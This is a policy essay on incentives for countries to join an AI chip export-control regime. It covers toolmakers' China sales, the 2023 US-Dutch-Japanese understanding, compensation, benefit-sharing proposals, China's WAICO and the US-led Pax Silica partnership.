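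If supply catches up with demand, excluding a country will cost Nvidia more, and the country will find it easier to rent computing power elsewhere or buy chips through a trader. Chinese chips and models would reduce the value of access further. A regime that relied on chip access alone would then appeal much less, especially to countries like Poland that need few chips and can rent the rest of their computing power.

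## What could persuade countries that make chips and chipmaking tools?

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can already buy AI chips, and their companies supply goods that the United States cannot easily replace. To win them over, a regime would have to reduce what they lose by joining or offer them something other than chips. The United States has made several such offers since 2022, most of them modest.

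### Sales at stake in China

Toolmakers have a lot to lose because Chinese chipmakers are among their largest customers.

| Company | Period | China's share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 2025 | 33% |
| ASML | 2026 (forecast) | about 20% |
| Tokyo Electron | Year to March 2025 | about 40% |
| Lam Research | Year to June 2025 | about a third |
| KLA | Year to June 2025 | about a third |
| Applied Materials | Year to October 2025 | about 30% |
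| SK Hynix | First half of 2024 | about 30% |
| Samsung (all products) | First half of 2024 | about a fifth |

ASML's 2025 figure comes from *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026), an article on a Dutch technology news site. ASML's forecast comes from *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times report. The other figures are approximations based on company accounts. The current shares for SK Hynix and Samsung are probably lower, because American AI companies have bought a lot of Korean memory since 2024.

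China's share of ASML's sales varies a lot. It rose from 27% to 42% within one quarter of 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025). It was 23% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's results. ASML expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, which implies about €9 billion from China, down from nearly €11 billion in 2025. Its sales to other countries should grow by about €14 billion, which is more than its total sales to China.

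The AI boom has therefore made it cheaper for toolmakers to give up Chinese orders. ASML's managers say they cannot meet demand in 2027 or 2028, even though the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). If it withheld machines from China, it could sell some of them to other customers. In October, Tokyo Electron forecast an 87% rise in operating profit, and its finance chief saw no sign of demand slowing (Reuters, *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns*, 2026). A slump in AI spending would quickly make Chinese customers valuable again.

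Estimates of what tighter controls would cost ASML vary widely. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut revenue by 14–15%. JP Morgan analysts estimate a 10% cut from the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would press allies to match American controls (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). But IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that ASML's service revenue from China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, at most 3% of its sales. Dassen's figure probably includes lost sales of new machines, which Chinese customers would not buy if nobody could repair them.

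People also disagree about how long the losses would last. Dassen argues that tighter controls would speed up Chinese competitors, and a Chinese industry representative whom Zhang interviewed expects China's lithography machines to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out anyway. If he is right, ASML would lose only a few years of Chinese sales by stopping now, but if Dassen is right, the controls would create a competitor that could take ASML's customers outside China.

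### The understanding of January 2023

The United States restricted exports of its chipmaking tools on 7 October 2022, after consulting its allies but before they agreed to do the same. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons for moving first: Chinese companies were buying tools as fast as they could, and the US government wanted to show that it would bear the same costs it was asking allies to bear.

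This was a gamble. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had mostly avoided fields that American companies dominated, because the research would have cost billions of dollars and won them little business. With the Americans out of China, they might have had that market to themselves, which could have made the research worthwhile. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

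In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding". People who knew its contents told CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to keep their firms from selling substitutes for the restricted American tools and to restrict sales of advanced lithography machines. The Dutch had blocked exports of extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019. CSIS inferred that the new restrictions also covered immersion machines, the most capable deep ultraviolet type. Taiwan had separately announced that it would support enforcement of the American rules.

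The governments published no text, probably because they hoped a quiet agreement would make China less likely to retaliate. The agreement's contents became clearer over the following months as each country issued its own rules. Japan required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands required them for several kinds of advanced tools. Neither country named China as the target.

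There is no public evidence that Washington paid either country. The benefits they appear to have received were more modest:

- The United States let them keep the terms secret.
- In December 2022 it put Shanghai Micro Electronics, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List, which made it harder for a future competitor of ASML, Nikon and Canon to buy foreign parts.
- In December 2024 it exempted both countries from a new foreign direct product rule on chipmaking tools.

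The narrow scope of the controls probably mattered more than any of these benefits. Dutch and Japanese firms could keep selling older machines, so both governments could join at a modest cost. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of deep ultraviolet machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. But Chinese engineers have used such machines to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips, so allowing these sales also weakened the controls.

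In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) calls the understanding between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands a political success because the three countries adopted joint controls in peacetime to deal with China, outside the older regimes. Kilcrease, a security analyst who had argued in 2023 for winning over allies, credits persistent diplomacy, detailed technical talks, a clear security case and goodwill built by working together on sanctions against Russia. But she considers the understanding a single tactical victory. Japan and the Netherlands never matched all the American controls. For example, they did not ban their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

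Her list of causes includes no material reward, which suggests that governments that already share a concern about China will accept limited controls for little in return. The understanding is weaker evidence about what would persuade them to give up the sales that the 2023 controls still allowed.

### A promise not to take each other's orders

Protection from backfilling, which the understanding gave firms, is the easiest benefit for a regime to offer. Governments need only tell each other which sales they have refused and instruct their licensing offices not to approve similar ones. CoCom's members had promised each other much the same.

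Such a promise most benefits companies with close foreign competitors. Without it, Lam Research could take the order if Japan stopped Tokyo Electron from selling an etching tool to China. ASML gains much less because it has few competitors in lithography. The promise also doesn't cover Chinese toolmakers, which will win some of the business regardless of what the allies do.

The 2023 understanding left gaps because it covered too few countries. CSIS wanted to add Germany, whose companies make key components for chipmaking tools, and South Korea, which has a small but sophisticated tool industry. Each country would give up sales but gain an assurance that the others would not take those sales.

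Allies may also want the United States to restrict its own companies. IO+ reports that Dutch critics object to the exemptions American companies keep getting, such as Nvidia's permission to sell advanced chips to China. A regime could require every member to report such exemptions and let other members make equivalent sales. This would limit the United States' freedom of action but would not require it to spend money.

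### The 2024 licence exception

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, to reward countries that match American controls. The law firm Covington explains how it works.

The bureau first required licences to export certain items to any country. These included quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment, metal 3D printers and the know-how for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the newest chips. It then waived the requirement for countries that adopted equivalent controls. A country can qualify item by item, without signing an agreement. In 2024, Canada qualified for every item in one category of quantum electronics, while Australia qualified for only some. If Australia adopted the missing controls, the bureau could add the remaining items to the table it publishes online.

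This design avoids two weaknesses of the offer the United States made to CoCom non-members in the 1980s. Every country can see what it has to do for each benefit, and countries that have done nothing do not receive the waiver. The design also requires the United States to give up very little.

But the reward is small for close allies. If a Japanese or Dutch buyer does not qualify, the American exporter can still apply for a licence, which the bureau presumes it will approve. Membership saves both companies some paperwork and a few weeks or months of waiting. The exception would be worth more to a country for which the bureau reviews applications case by case, because its companies cannot be sure of approval.

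Several countries adopted these controls, but not necessarily because of the exception. Britain, France, Spain, Canada and Italy were already drafting common entries with the United States outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The exception may have encouraged them to finish sooner.

A regime could use the same design for AI compute by requiring licences to export chipmaking tools and design software to every country, then waiving them for members. TSMC and Samsung depend heavily on American tools, so the waiver would be very valuable to Taiwan and South Korea. But both countries can buy those tools freely now, and would see the new requirement as a threat. The bureau avoided most of this resentment in 2024 by starting with goods that few companies trade.

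### Permits for Korean and Taiwanese factories

American permission matters much more to companies with factories in China. By common industry estimates, Samsung makes roughly 40% of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes roughly 40% of its working memory (DRAM) in Wuxi. TSMC runs a smaller factory in Nanjing. All three companies need American tools and spare parts to keep these factories running.

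When the United States introduced its controls in October 2022, it gave the Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorisations to keep buying equipment. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, said in February 2023 that the government would probably cap how advanced the factories could become. In October 2023 the United States gave Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended permission as "validated end users", approved buyers who need no individual licences, and it later gave TSMC the same status.

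In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the status from the Korean companies at the end of the year, and it soon did the same to TSMC. It said it would license what the companies needed to run their existing factories, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade them. It then replaced the open-ended permissions with annual approvals for 2026.

The permits cost the US government nothing, and American toolmakers earn money from the sales they allow. The security risk also looks limited. The Washington think tank CEPA argues that Korean and Japanese factories in China pose little threat as long as they do not make the most advanced chips. It expects the companies to keep these factories but put more of their new investment elsewhere.

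These permits would be one of the few benefits a regime could offer that are large enough to sway South Korea. An open-ended permit for factories owned by companies from member countries would protect investments worth tens of billions of dollars. A one-year approval is worth much less, because a company planning to install new equipment needs to know whether it can maintain that equipment for a decade.

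The United States has so far used the permits mainly to control what the companies do, and has not publicly made them conditional on South Korea adopting matching export rules. If it did, the South Korean government might see the offer of permits as a penalty, because South Korean companies didn't need them before October 2022.

### Compensation and joint research

A regime could also compensate members for some of their losses. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States has to acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies if it wants their cooperation to last. He notes that even Japan's 2023 decision was controversial at home because some politicians and business leaders feared for companies that relied on Chinese customers. *The Alliance Tax*, a China Focus essay published at the University of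 California, San Diego, similarly argues that Washington has measured success by how many countries join and given too little weight to what joining costs them.

Full compensation would be expensive. ASML expects a gross margin of about 56%, so losing all €9 billion of its Chinese sales would cost it about €5 billion a year in gross profit, minus whatever it earned by selling the machines elsewhere. Voters might also object to compensating a company that made a profit of €5 billion in one quarter.

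No government has offered to reimburse allied companies on this scale for lost exports to China. The closest American precedent is the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. Recipients, including TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, must limit their expansion in China for ten years. So chipmakers will accept such conditions for a large enough sum, but the subsidies also paid for American factories, and they went to the companies rather than their governments. The act set aside a further $500 million over five years for international work on chips and telecoms, about a tenth of the gross profit that ASML could lose in one year.

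Joint research funding would be easier to defend than payments for lost sales, since it produces something all members can use. It would also address the worry that companies will do less research if they lose revenue. Members could fund research on new lithography methods or ways to verify what a chip is doing, and share the results only with companies in member countries. They would still argue about which country hosted the laboratories and whose companies owned the patents.

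Another possibility is to help toolmakers find new customers. In early 2023 CSIS noted that the United States, Japan, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan all planned to subsidise chip factories. It thought that, with a good deal of luck, demand from the new factories could replace Chinese demand, so that toolmakers would lose no sales overall. Something like this has happened for ASML, though more because of private spending on AI than because of any joint investment plan.

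The main objection to compensation is that it rewards holding out. In the earlier invented example of three suppliers, the first country needed 2.5 to join, the second needed 3, and the third, which had little fear of the target, needed 5. If the founders pay each country only what it needs, every supplier has a reason to join last and to play down its concern about the target. Paying everyone 5 would remove that reason but raise the bill from 10.5 to 15. Japan and the Netherlands, which restricted their toolmakers in 2023 without being paid, would also have good reason to complain if a latecomer received money.

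Companies can exaggerate their losses too, and the wide range of estimates for ASML shows how hard it would be to check their claims. A regime could limit both problems by using a published payment formula that covers early members and gives late ones less. It could also pay only for a few years, while companies look for other customers. Even then, compensation makes most sense for specific new demands, such as a ban on servicing old machines, because those losses are easier to measure.

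### Legal powers and help with enforcement

Some allies lack the legal authority to copy the American controls. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* compares their laws. Most allies can, however, control products missing from the older regimes' lists. The Netherlands did so in 2023 under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state act alone for reasons of public security. Japan did so under a 1949 law.

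Allies have much weaker powers than the United States to restrict exports to named companies. The EU and its member states have no equivalent of the Entity List and must use sanctions instead, which require all 27 governments to agree. Japan's list covers organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses. When CSIS compared the laws, no ally had publicly listed Chinese AI or chip companies as the United States had. Taiwan later added Huawei and the foundry SMIC to its own list, in June 2025.

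Allies also have few ways to restrict a harmless-looking product based on how the buyer will use it. Their end-use rules mostly cover weapons of mass destruction and military equipment, while American rules also cover the production of advanced chips. So a Dutch official may be able to block the export of a listed machine to a Chinese chip factory, but not an unlisted part for the same factory.

CSIS concludes that weak laws cannot fully explain why allies have done less than the United States, because allies have not used all the powers they already have. Their willingness to act and capacity to enforce the rules also matter. A regime could help with enforcement by sharing intelligence on front companies, training licensing officers and drafting model laws. This would require little beyond staff time, although intelligence agencies would worry about exposing their sources. In April 2024,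 American, Japanese and South Korean agencies agreed to share information on illegal technology transfers.

Access to American intelligence is a real benefit, but it mainly attracts governments that already want the controls to work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that smugglers tend to exploit gaps between national rules. A minister who worries about those gaps will value the intelligence, but one who thinks the controls harm domestic industry may prefer not to receive it.

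### Protection against retaliation

China's ambassador warned the Netherlands that China "won't just swallow" stricter controls. Members of a regime could promise to share the damage or respond together if China punishes one of them. CFR's *Strengthening Strategic Technology Cooperation Between South Korea and United States* recommends that the two countries discuss such "collective resilience". It notes that Chip 4, an American-led group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, does not treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. The political scientist Victor Cha has proposed a stronger version, in which countries jointly threaten to withhold goods that China would struggle to get elsewhere.

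Deterring retaliation lowers R, the expected cost of retaliation, but sharing losses alone leaves it unchanged. Suppose that joining gives each of five members a 20% chance of suffering damage worth 10, so R is 2. If they split every loss equally, each member pays 2 whenever China retaliates against any of the five, and R is still 5 × 20% × 2 = 2. Sharing spares each country from bearing a full loss alone, which a small or cautious government may value highly. But R falls only if China retaliates less often because it can no longer isolate one country.

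The EU's anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, is meant to deter such pressure. It applies when another country uses trade or investment to force a policy change on the EU or a member state. The European Commission investigates first, normally for up to four months, and national governments then decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place. If talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, limits on investment or exclusion from public contracts. No single government can veto the finding, which would help the Netherlands if another member state opposed it for fear of losing Chinese trade.

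The EU had not used its Anti-Coercion Instrument by early 2026, so the instrument's deterrent value is uncertain. It is slow, and a tariff on Chinese cars would not get yttrium to a factory that had run out. It also does not protect Japan or South Korea. A regime could add shared mineral stocks, which would help immediately, and a commitment by all members to respond together. The stocks would cost money every year, and a joint response could start a wider trade war, which would be expensive for members with large sales to China.

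Companies would also need protection from Chinese retaliation. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could then be punished in China for obeying the regime or in the Netherlands for ignoring it. Members could agree to compensate companies for fines and seized assets, but China could then decide how much members have to pay.

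## What else could a regime offer countries that make no chips?

Many importing countries have no chip companies to compensate and could not afford a large data centre even if the United States let them buy the chips for one. Several proposals add benefit sharing to attract these countries. Those that profit most from AI would pass on part of their gains as computing power, access to models, training or money. China now offers some of the same things, with no known export rules attached.

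### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adapts the bargain of Atoms for Peace, the American nuclear programme of the 1950s. Members would make three commitments:

- to regulate the most advanced AI systems at home
- to share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little
- to keep non-members from undermining the first two commitments, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing

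The safety rules would cover only models that could contribute to a global catastrophe and leave the rest to national law. Governments would find the developers of such models by monitoring cloud companies' largest customers.

Regulation and export controls both impose costs on members. Benefit sharing compensates for these costs by raising M to offset C in the participation condition. The export controls protect the arrangement, because a developer gains little by moving to a country with looser rules if that country cannot get chips. The countries that profit most from AI would have to contribute, so the United States would probably pay the largest share. O'Keefe wants the recipients to help write the terms from the beginning and to choose the benefits that suit them.

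A central body would set standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The body's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful members would also use their own intelligence and law enforcement agencies. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. The United States and its allies would form the core, so at first the arrangement could look much like a new CoCom. However, O'Keefe expects the weaker members to want procedures that restrain the strongest.

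O'Keefe names several unsolved problems. Nobody knows whether inspectors could verify compliance at a cost that members would accept. Governments might enforce the rules leniently against their national champions, or develop advanced AI themselves and resist outside checks on it. Arms control bodies have often been short of money, as the International Atomic Energy Agency was again in 2026. If China succeeds in building its own chip industry, the arrangement would be much weaker unless China joined.

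The main problem with benefit sharing is that a country could collect chips and model weights (the trained parameters that make a model work) and then leave the regime. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a comment from Harvard Law School, raises the related worry that poorer countries might take the technology and give nothing back. It also argues that the United States would gain by moving first because it could stop China from building its own group, though China has since founded one.

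### What each benefit costs and is worth

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) examines what countries could share and why they might do so. The table draws partly on its analysis.

| Benefit | Cost to the giver | Worth to the receiver | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised access to models | Low per user | High where people are online | Yes, at once |
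| Reserved computing capacity | Moderate, but high when chips are scarce | High if the country has developers | Yes, if the machines are abroad |
| Shared data centres | High | High, with some local control | Difficult once built |
| Adaptation to local languages and needs | Low | High where existing models work badly | Not if the data and weights are public |
| Training of officials and engineers | Low | Moderate, since some will emigrate | Only future places |
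| Cash | High | Its full value, for any purpose | Only future payments |

In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Subsidizing a million subscriptions at full price would cost $240 million a year. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as streaming services do, but customers elsewhere might get the lower price by disguising their location. A subsidy also wouldn't help people without an internet connection, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. People who are online may get much of the benefit from free versions and falling prices without any regime.

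Reserving computing power for countries that make no chips would cost little by the industry's standards. Setting aside 1,000 H100s for each of 50 countries would cost about $1.25 billion, or a day of Nvidia's data centre revenue, plus buildings and electricity. If a cloud company ran the machines, it could adjust or end a country's access and check that nobody was training a dangerous model. But Dennis and colleagues point out that computing power is of limited use without engineers and data.

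A shared data centre could work like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with several governments paying for equipment that none of them could justify alone. The host country would gain some control over the machines and could keep or resell the chips if it left the regime, while the other governments would still depend on a data centre in another country. Engineers might eventually build chips that stop working outside an approved site, but nobody yet knows how well such controls would resist a determined government.

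Improving AI in underserved languages costs much less. Aya, a project of the Canadian company Cohere, collected public training data in dozens of languages that most models handle poorly. Local developers could use such data to build tools for farming or health care. Countries outside the regime can also use public data, so it gives them no reason to join, but a regime could reserve help from engineers for its members.

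Training is also cheap, but it doesn't always benefit the country that sends the students. In 2022, according to one estimate, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Officials are probably less likely than researchers to emigrate. If a regime taught them to license re-exports and inspect data centres, it would also reduce the cost of compliance, as legal help did for members of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

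Recipients can spend cash on whatever they need most, such as electricity or schools, but voters in rich countries may object to paying it. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. Dennis and colleagues also discuss a fund that would own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends, so payments would grow with the industry. Someone would first have to buy or donate the shares.

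The United States has so far offered other countries little financial help in getting access to AI. In 2024 it pledged $100 million through a partnership to expand access to AI in developing countries, enough to buy about 4,000 H100s. Its Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million in financing for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

Givers and receivers also want different things. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives for benefit sharing: economic development, a country's ability to make its own choices about technology, and the interests of the leading AI powers. Remote access suits a leading power because the power can cut off a country that breaks the rules. A government that wants more independence would prefer to have its own engineers, data centres and models, which are much harder to take away.

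### A joint laboratory

Some treaty proposals would give members a share in a common AI laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several, most of which define the laboratory's role by the number of computing operations used to train a model.

Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory develop models above 10²³ operations, and would ban models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ altogether. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil set the threshold for their Multinational AGI Consortium at 10²⁴. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would instead reserve for a joint laboratory any model whose risks exceeded a "tolerable" level. The 10²³ and 10²⁴ thresholds are low compared with EU law, which treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations.

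A joint laboratory could give an importing country a stake in research it could not afford alone, and jobs for scientists who might otherwise move to California. The laboratory could keep the model weights and let members use its models remotely, so a country that left would lose access. But the United States would have to stop its companies from developing their most valuable products, which would be a far larger sacrifice than offering any of the benefits in the table. China would have to do the same, or its companies would take over the market.

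A laboratory without a monopoly would be more realistic. It could study safety, or develop models for medicine and agriculture, while companies kept doing their own work under the members' rules. Scholefield and colleagues would hold an international laboratory to the same safety checks as companies. They also report the argument that a laboratory would attract technical experts to the body that oversees the agreement, which would help if the regime's inspectors had to understand what a data centre was being used for. But with this kind of laboratory, membership would be worth less to a country that had hoped for a share in the most advanced models.

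The same review cites research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement. This finding favours commercially valuable benefits that members can lose, such as reserved computing capacity, over general promises to cooperate on research.

### China's cooperation body

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members by August. China ratified the agreement in November, when its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to a blog post about a ministry briefing, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026).

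Any country may join the organisation. A council of members makes decisions, and a secretariat carries them out. The organisation's priorities are to train people and widen access to AI, to match countries that need technology with suppliers, and to support the UN's work on AI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the organisation as an infrastructure and training initiative aimed at the Global South.

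Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are members, and are among the five countries that the American chip rule of November 2026 singled out. They had joined by July, so the rule cannot have been their reason for joining. Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Vietnam, Kenya and South Africa are also members. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were not on the August list, and no major Western democracy has signed.

WAICO membership has brought few measurable benefits so far. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all the places went to WAICO's 37 members besides China, each would get about 27 a year. But Xi offered them to developing countries generally, so a country may not need to join WAICO to receive some.

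According to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute says WAICO provides a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure. The fund's size is unclear, and a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* notes that little is known about how the organisation will work or pay for its projects.

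### Chinese models and chips

Chinese companies already offer something more useful than WAICO membership by publishing the weights of models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Anyone can download these models, adapt them to a local language and run them on their own machines, and the companies cannot take back a downloaded copy. The Chinese institute contrasts this with American technology, which it says comes with political conditions. A government worried about being cut off has good reason to value any model it can keep, including those from the American companies that also publish weights.

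Future Chinese models may not be as easy to get. Asia Society cites public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models, although the leaders of Chinese AI companies said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing them. A country that relies on today's models could keep using them, but those models would gradually fall behind newer ones.

China's offer is weaker in hardware. Huawei's Ascend chips give countries an alternative to Nvidia, but Asia Society found that a shortage of computing power constrained China's own developers. China therefore has few advanced chips to spare. A government that wants a very large data centre still needs American chips, but one that mainly wants software for its ministries or schools may manage with a Chinese model and rented machines.

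### How China's offer raises the price of loyalty

Competition from China reduces the value of what a regime can offer. In an invented example, access to the best American models is worth 10 to a country with no alternative, and the burden of complying with the regime is 4, so the country gains 6 by joining. If it can download a free Chinese model that provides 7 of those 10, American access adds only 3, and joining leaves it 1 worse off. If the regime also makes it remove Chinese equipment, at a loss of 2, joining leaves it 3 worse off, and the founders have to offer at least that much more to persuade it.

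Free Chinese models compete directly with subsidised access to American ones, but they make reserved computing capacity more valuable, because a country needs machines to run them. A regime that offered capacity and let members run any safe model on it would therefore lose less to Chinese competition than one that offered subsidised access to American models. However, American companies and officials would probably dislike paying for machines that ran Chinese software.

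A country can belong to both WAICO and a chip regime unless one of them forbids it. If the regime's founders required members to leave WAICO, they would have to compensate them for leaving, including for any Chinese retaliation. The founders might make better use of their incentives by asking only for what the controls need, such as checks on re-exports and on who rents data centres.

Governments can also use the Chinese offer to bargain. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of courting the Global South and using its support to shape international rules on AI. A country that both sides want can ask each for more, even if it has no intention of switching. American officials cannot easily tell how serious a threat to switch is, so they may offer some governments more than they need to and lose others.

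### What importing countries ask for

Many governments have said what they want from AI cooperation, though often in general terms. By late February 2026, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which came out of a summit hosted by India. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* reports that the declaration promotes secure, inclusive and sustainable AI, and that its initiatives include workforce training and a "Trusted AI Commons".

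The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include India, Pakistan and several Central Asian countries, have been more specific about money. Their declaration, translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, calls for investment in members' AI projects with support from a consortium of their banks. It also calls for respect for national sovereignty and a balance between development and security. China and Russia are also members, so the declaration doesn't reflect only what importing countries want.

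Governments' actions also suggest what these countries want. India's national AI programme supports local applications built on open-source models, which would leave Indian developers less dependent on a foreign supplier. Kazakhstan sent its AI minister to sign the WAICO agreement, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Their choice of ministers suggests that both countries expected economic benefits as well as diplomatic ones. In Pakistan, another founding member, Khalid's column *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO* (2026) welcomed the prospect of computing power under national control.

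Countries also want a say in the rules. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO gives its members a formal seat, though it is not yet clear how much influence they will have over China. The US government wrote the AI Diffusion Rule alone, and Poland's reaction suggests that importing countries would resent even a generous package if they had no part in designing it.

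### Paying countries to stay behind

Critics object that these bargains preserve a hierarchy in which a few countries keep the ability to make chips and train the most advanced models, while the rest receive services in return for accepting the arrangement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty drew the same complaint, and O'Keefe acknowledges that some in the Global South think its benefit-sharing programmes fell short of their ambitious aims. Xi appealed to this grievance in July 2026 when he spoke of preventing a "new historical injustice" in AI.

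*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) starts from existing imbalances between countries and argues that rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects who benefits from AI. Dennis and colleagues describe how sharing could worsen these imbalances. If a country's hospitals and tax offices come to depend on a foreign model and the supplier withdraws it, the country may be worse off than if it had never had access. A supplier could also forbid recipients to develop competing models or require them to use a particular cloud company.

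The same criticism applies to China's offer. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and questions whether WAICO's open membership will produce real pluralism or just spread Chinese standards. Open-weight models reduce dependence on China, but a country that relied on Chinese engineers, chips and updates would still be vulnerable.

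Supporters of a bargain can reply that the hierarchy already exists. Most countries cannot make advanced chips, with or without a regime, and they currently have no agreed claim on the benefits. This is a good argument for countries with no prospect of an AI industry, but it is less convincing for India or Brazil, which might develop their own advanced systems and would have to accept limits on them.

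A regime could answer part of the objection by helping members move into the industry. Dennis and colleagues think developing countries have a better chance in chip packaging, assembly and data centres than in chip manufacturing, which needs enormous investment and existing expertise. The drawback for the founders is that a country with a successful packaging industry could eventually supply the target too. Staying in the regime would then mean giving up those sales, so the regime would have to offer that country more.

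## What has Pax Silica offered its members, and what has it asked of them?

Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains, already has most of the members a chip regime would need. By October 2026 it had 25, including four of the five most important places for making AI chips. They joined by signing a short statement of shared aims that does not require them to control any exports.

### From seven members to 25

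The State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven founding countries and a total of 25 by August 2026.

| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel | 7 |
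| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| Between February and June 2026 | Four others | 14 |
| June 2026 | Ten, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Greece and Kazakhstan | 24 |
| July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

The January entries come from the Hudson Institute (2026). Most of the June entries come from Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026) and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). MLex counted ten new members that month, so four others must have joined after India. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, still gave the total as 25 in late October.

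Durante, of the National University of Singapore, told Fortune (2025) that the United States picked Japan and South Korea as founders because they make advanced chips, Australia for its critical minerals, Britain because it helps set technical standards and shares intelligence, and Israel for its strength in AI and defence technology. The Netherlands took part in the first talks but did not sign until June.

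The status of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, is less certain. *Pax Silica*, from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, lists it as a guest along with the EU, Canada and the OECD. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries "plus the European Union and Taiwan", which fits a total of 25 if Taiwan takes part without having signed.

Some governments probably joined to avoid being left out. India was not among the founders, and Bhandari (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, recalls worries that it had missed an opportunity. India signed two months after the founding, on the last day of the AI summit it hosted. The European Commission, which signed for the EU, said it expected better coordination among allies and new opportunities for European companies (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). For Israel and the UAE,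 the group also had diplomatic value. In Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), Helberg likens Pax Silica to the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements in which the UAE and other Arab states established relations with Israel.

### The founding declaration

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long and mostly states intentions. Its signatories "encourage" partnerships, "seek" solutions and "understand the importance" of working together. The main benefit they offer is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology, which elsewhere in the text runs from minerals and energy to chips and the most advanced models.

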